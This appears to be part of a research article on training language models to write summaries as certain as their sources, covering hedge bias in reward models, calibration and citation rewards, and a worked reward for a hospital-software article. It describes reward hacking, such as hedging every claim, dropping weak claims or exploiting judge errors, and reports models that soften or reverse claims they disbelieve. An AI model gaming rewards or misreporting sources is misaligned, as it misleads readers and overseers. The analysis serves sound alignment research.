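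A training example could put "speaker: Medisort; interest: sells the software; basis: not given; check: none reported" before claim C and ask whether to buy the software. The target answer would mention the 30% figure and explain why it is a weak reason to buy. Another example would attribute the same figure to an independent trial, and its target answer would give the figure more weight. Some examples should contain a wrong label, such as "independent trial" before a sentence that names Medisort as the source, so that the model learns to check the label against the text.

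The graded medical claims collected by Tayebi Arasteh would be poor data for training models to act on source labels, because a model could learn to recognise which database a claim came from, and the collection lacks the documents that would show who is making each claim.

Labelling every claim in a pre-training collection would be expensive. Gao and colleagues used about 1,500 GPU hours just to have a model write a two- or three-word topic for each document, roughly as much as they used to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Khalifa and colleagues suggest adding IDs only to sources known to be reliable to save money. That makes sense for citations, but grading only those sources would leave out the claims that most need a label. Fine-tuning on a few thousand carefully labelled articles is a more realistic start.

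To check what the model had learned, a developer could test it on companies and subjects that weren't in the training data. For example, its advice should stay the same when the only change to the label is swapping Medisort for another company that sells its own software.

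## Can training make summaries as certain as their sources?

A developer could try rewarding a model directly for keeping attributions, as in "Medisort, which sells the software, says it cuts waits by 30%". But models usually also learn from people's preferences, which tend to favour plain statements over hedged ones. Other training methods have made models better at stating their own confidence and at citing the right passage. A model can do both and still write summaries that are more certain than their sources.

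### The bias against hedges

In preference training, people choose between two answers to the same question, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Its scores then guide the main model's training. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model on answers about capital cities, worded to sound more or less sure. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with phrases like "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86.

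Zhou and colleagues also searched four collections of preference data, including one of summaries. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people were avoiding hedges rather than looking for confident language. The difference in hedging is small, and some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse in other ways. But the test on capital cities suggests that the reward model had learned to penalise the hedge itself.

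People read a plain statement as a confident one. When 25 people had to decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up, they relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. When the AI hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. A summary that drops "Medisort says" may therefore sound as certain to readers as one that adds "definitely".

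The bias has outlasted that early reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it alongside four newer ones. They argue that a good reward model should rank answers in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

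Fein and colleagues then found a partial remedy. They subtracted the average activations for direct answers from those for hedged answers to get a direction that represents hedging, then removed it from the reward model's calculations. The corrected reward models gave higher scores to direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and to hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The study did not examine how much of the bias a language model picks up in training, or how much the correction would reduce it.

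This correction would stop the reward model from penalizing hedges in summaries, but the model would still have to compare each summary with its article. Without that comparison, it has no basis for rewarding "may" in claim E, about the small study, and a firm statement in claim A, the ministry's figure.

### Rewards for well-judged confidence

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, based their reward on what a text leads its readers to believe. Under their definition, a text is calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated forecasts. They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

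1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and another model merged them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, the merged version expressed high confidence in it. Llama was then fine-tuned on these merged paragraphs.
2. Llama wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to answer a related trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

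If the paragraph leads the reader to give the right answer a 90% probability, the reward is about −0.11. At 50% it is −0.69, and at 1% it is −4.61. The reward therefore penalizes a confident mistake much more than an "I'm not sure".

Both human and simulated readers made forecasts that were much better calibrated than after training for factual accuracy alone, and at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to biographies, which this training had not included. In one biography, the model gave 75% confidence that a racing-car designer had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren.

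Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a simpler reward for models that reason before they answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and receives:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

The squared term is the Brier score, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scores −0.01.

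A model might seem able to exploit this by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence. It would earn nothing that way. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero the model would get for a deliberate mistake.

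Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that each require two paragraphs to answer. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the right confidence depended partly on what evidence was in the prompt. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

| Training | Correct | Calibration error | Correct, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
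|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar questions, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse, while the combined reward roughly halved the original calibration error. More recent methods build on this idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to attach a confidence to each claim in a long text.

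These rewards all need known answers, which news claims rarely have. To train a model to write summaries, a developer would have to replace the answers with a judgement of how well the article supports each claim.

### Training models to cite

Citation training starts from the source text, which seems closer to what a summary needs. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with human preferences to quote evidence for its answers. When it declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its success rate reached 90% on one question set and 80% on another.

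Human ratings are expensive, so Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, had the model supply the reward itself. Their method deletes the cited sentences from the document and measures how likely the model is to write the same statement. Then it keeps only the cited sentences and measures again:

reward = log(probability with only the cited sentences) − log(probability without them)

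Suppose a model has a 40% chance of writing a statement about Medisort when it sees only claim C, and a 1% chance when it sees the article without claim C. The reward for citing claim C is log(0.40/0.01) ≈ 3.7. The reward for citing the ministry's figure instead would be much smaller.

For each statement, Chuang and colleagues generated up to ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer the answers with these citations over the original answers. This raised the average F1 score for citations from 73.8 to 77.9 on a benchmark of long documents. The score rose to 79.1 when they also selected citations this way for the trained model's answers.

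The two answers in each pair make the same statements and differ only in their citations. If a summary says that the software cuts waits by 30%, this training may give the summary a better link to claim C, but it doesn't teach the model to mention Medisort.

### The model's confidence and the source's support

"Calibrated wording" can mean wording that matches either the model's own confidence or the source's support for a claim. Much of the recent training work aims to match the model's confidence. Researchers usually estimate that confidence by asking the model the same question several times. They treat the model as confident if its answers agree, in which case its wording should sound confident too.

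Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges carry this information across 13 models and 11 datasets. They required only that each model use a word like "probably" consistently, even if people mean something different by it. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. Within one type of task, the prediction was off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

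Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order across tasks, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether such a model hedges than from whether it chose "likely" or "possibly".

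Training can improve the match considerably. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers whose hedges come from a fixed table of confidence levels. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give a confidence score for each sentence, and another model turns the scores into hedges. During training, the first model also predicts how well its scores match its actual confidence, and good answers earn extra reward when that prediction is accurate.

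On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, training raised the score for Llama 3.1 8B's numbers from 0.60 to 0.84 and for Qwen3 8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5's numbers scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to help. The match stayed about as good after the numbers were converted to words.

A model could score perfectly on this measure and still write a bad summary of the hospital article. If it answers "it cuts waits by 30%" every time someone asks about the software, it counts as confident and doesn't need to hedge to score well, however weak Medisort's evidence is.

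The two aims can also conflict. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which agreed with the models' beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the result of a large study. The models had to summarise what each document said. A summary passed if it reported the claim at full strength, even if it added a clearly separate note of disagreement.

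Every alignment-trained model did worse on claims it disbelieved, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims", and others stated the opposite of what the document said. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and relayed only 66.7% of the documents that contradicted its beliefs. When a model softens a claim it doubts, its wording matches its own confidence but gives the reader a wrong impression of the source.

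Belem and colleagues found almost no link between models' beliefs and changes in certainty, but they used ordinary scientific findings. Zahraei and colleagues used many claims that models firmly reject, such as health misinformation, and they also found almost no gap where the models had no firm belief. A model probably has no beliefs about Medisort's software, so its beliefs are unlikely to distort claim C.

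### Preference pairs for faithful summaries

Most of the gap in Zahraei and colleagues' experiment appeared after pre-training, and preference training usually made the largest difference. The method was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model without a separate reward model, making the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, the gap was 4.2 points before DPO and 31.2 after it. On safety-related and social topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed a claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

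Zahraei and colleagues then rebuilt the training pairs so that the preferred text was a faithful summary of a document that conflicted with the model's beliefs. Repeating only the DPO stage with these pairs cut the gap from 21.6 points to 10.7. This is encouraging evidence that preference pairs can teach a model to report a source's claims even when they conflict with its beliefs. But about half the gap remained, and such conflicts are only one cause of lost certainty.

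Their scoring, which counts a change from "confirmed" to "claims" as a failure, also shows why faithful wording and attribution need separate checks. If the hospital article had said that Medisort's tests confirmed a 30% cut, a summary could say "Medisort says its tests confirmed a 30% cut." This keeps the strength of the company's claim and makes clear that only the company vouches for it.

Other recent preference pairs for summaries target unsupported content. In *TrueBrief* (2026), the rejected texts contain increasing amounts of invented material. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes 1,513 pairs for which an automatic verifier checked each claim against a patient's records. Its scoring penalises unsupported claims most heavily but also rewards coverage, because a very short summary could otherwise score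 well by making almost no claims. A summary that states Medisort's 30% figure as fact could still pass a lenient verifier.

### A training pair and a reward for the hospital article

A pair aimed at attribution loss could use the article and the instruction "Summarise this for a hospital manager" as the prompt, with these two sentences as alternatives:

- **Preferred:** Medisort, which sells the software, says it cuts waits by 30%.
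- **Rejected:** Medisort's software, which the ministry has under contract, cuts waits by 30%.

Both sentences name the company, give the right number and contain only information from the article. The rejected sentence is also one word longer. If preferred texts were always longer, the model might learn only to write more. Chuang and colleagues had a similar problem because their improved citations tended to be longer, so they added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers.

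Even thousands of such pairs would teach the model to hedge well-supported claims if the preferred summary always had more attribution and caution. The collection also needs pairs in which the rejected summary is too cautious. For example, an edited article could say that a large independent trial found that the software cut waits by 30%. The preferred summary would credit the trial and state its result firmly, while the rejected one would say that the software "may reportedly" cut waits.

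With a reward, the developer can score any summary the model writes instead of comparing two prepared ones. Here is a simple illustration:

reward = claims covered − 2 × total gap between summary grades and source grades

Here, a grade is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a reader would rely on a claim. A careful reader of the whole article gives the source grade, and a reader who has only the summary gives the summary grade. Both readers could be simulated, like the one Band and colleagues used. The gap is the absolute difference between the two grades, so overstatement and understatement both increase it.

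Suppose that the source grades are 0.8 for claim A and 0.3 for claims C and E. Three summaries cover those claims:

- **Flat:** Hospital patients wait 41 days on average. Medisort's software cuts waits by 30% and reduces missed appointments.
- **Hedged:** Patients may reportedly wait around 41 days. Software could possibly cut waits by 30% and might perhaps reduce missed appointments.
- **Faithful:** Patients wait 41 days on average, according to health ministry figures. Medisort, which sells the software, says it cuts waits by 30%. A small study suggests it may reduce missed appointments.

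The grades of 0.9 for flat statements and 0.1 for hedged ones roughly follow how often people relied on such answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The other numbers are invented.

| Summary | Grade of A | Grade of C | Grade of E | Reward | Reward if only overstatement counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hedged | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Faithful | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

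The flat summary has gaps of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, so its reward is 3 − 2 × 1.3 = 0.4. The hedged summary has gaps of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, so its reward is 3 − 2 × 1.1 = 0.8.

The last column shows why the penalty has to cover both overstatement and understatement. If only overstatement counted, the hedged summary would get full marks, and training would not reward the model for telling the manager that the ministry's figure is the best supported. If only understatement counted, the flat summary would get 3.0 instead.

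A single number per claim is convenient for training but leaves out much of the record described earlier. "Some people say the software cuts waits by 30%" might also get a grade of 0.3, in which case it would score as well as the sentence that names Medisort. A developer should therefore add a separate check that the summary attributes the claim to the right speaker and mentions any interest the article discloses.

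### How the training could go wrong

A model trained on this reward might still learn to add "reportedly" to every claim. Four of the five claims in the hospital article are weak, so hedging all five is nearly right. Suppose claims B and D also have a source grade of 0.3 and the developer multiplies the gap by 1 instead of 2. A summary that hedges all five claims would then get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, more than the 3.0 for the faithful summary of three. With a multiplier of 2, it would get only 2.0. The training set should also include many articles with mostly strong claims, where hedging every claim lowers the reward more.

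*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) lists excessive hedging as one way models exploit flaws in a reward for summaries. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a direct safeguard for image captions. A typical caption may contain one to three hedges without penalty, and each additional hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by about 39%. A fixed allowance would suit summaries less well, because a radiology report may need a hedge in almost every sentence. The allowance should depend on how many hedges the source contains, but even then a program that only counts hedges can't determine whether "may" applies to the small study or to the ministry's figure.

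Leaving out weak claims is another way to score well. In the illustrative reward, each claim adds 1 minus twice its gap, so a claim with a gap above 0.5 lowers the total. Stating claim C flatly would add −0.2, so omitting it scores better. Omitting a weak claim is often right in a short summary. But a model that often words weak claims badly might learn to report only official figures, and a manager deciding whether to renew the contract needs to know about Medisort's claim and the rumoured cancellation. Giving more credit for claims that matter to the reader's question would help, as long as someone other than the model decides which claims those are.

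The hardest problem is the model judge. If it wrongly treats "reportedly" as full attribution, the model will learn to use that word because it is the easiest way to earn the reward. A simulated reader could also overrate companies' claims. If it gave Medisort's claim a source grade of 0.8 even after reading the whole article, the flat version would have a gap of only 0.1 and earn 0.8 for that claim. Training would then teach the model to repeat the reader's mistake.

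Belem and colleagues' judge was good enough to compare averages over many texts, but training uses its judgment of each summary. Random errors mostly slow learning, but the model can learn to exploit consistent ones. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several automatic measures to build preference pairs. This makes any one measure harder to exploit, but helps little if they all share a weakness, such as accepting a claim whenever its number appears in the source. SmoothScore has a similar weakness because it removes the speaker before scoring a conclusion, so it would be a poor reward on its own.

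Correcting a known bias can also create the opposite one. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalised long correct answers, and sometimes scored short wrong ones higher, after developers trained them on data curated to stop them favouring long answers. Zhou and colleagues warn that swapping the labels on preference data to favour hedges could introduce new biases. The effect might resemble that of the prompts that made models treat good statistics as unreliable along with bad ones.

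A developer can check for these problems by scoring summaries with a judge that wasn't used in training and having people grade a sample. The sample should include summaries of paired articles that differ only in who makes the claim. If the model writes "reportedly" for both, it has learned a phrase that the judge used in training scores highly.
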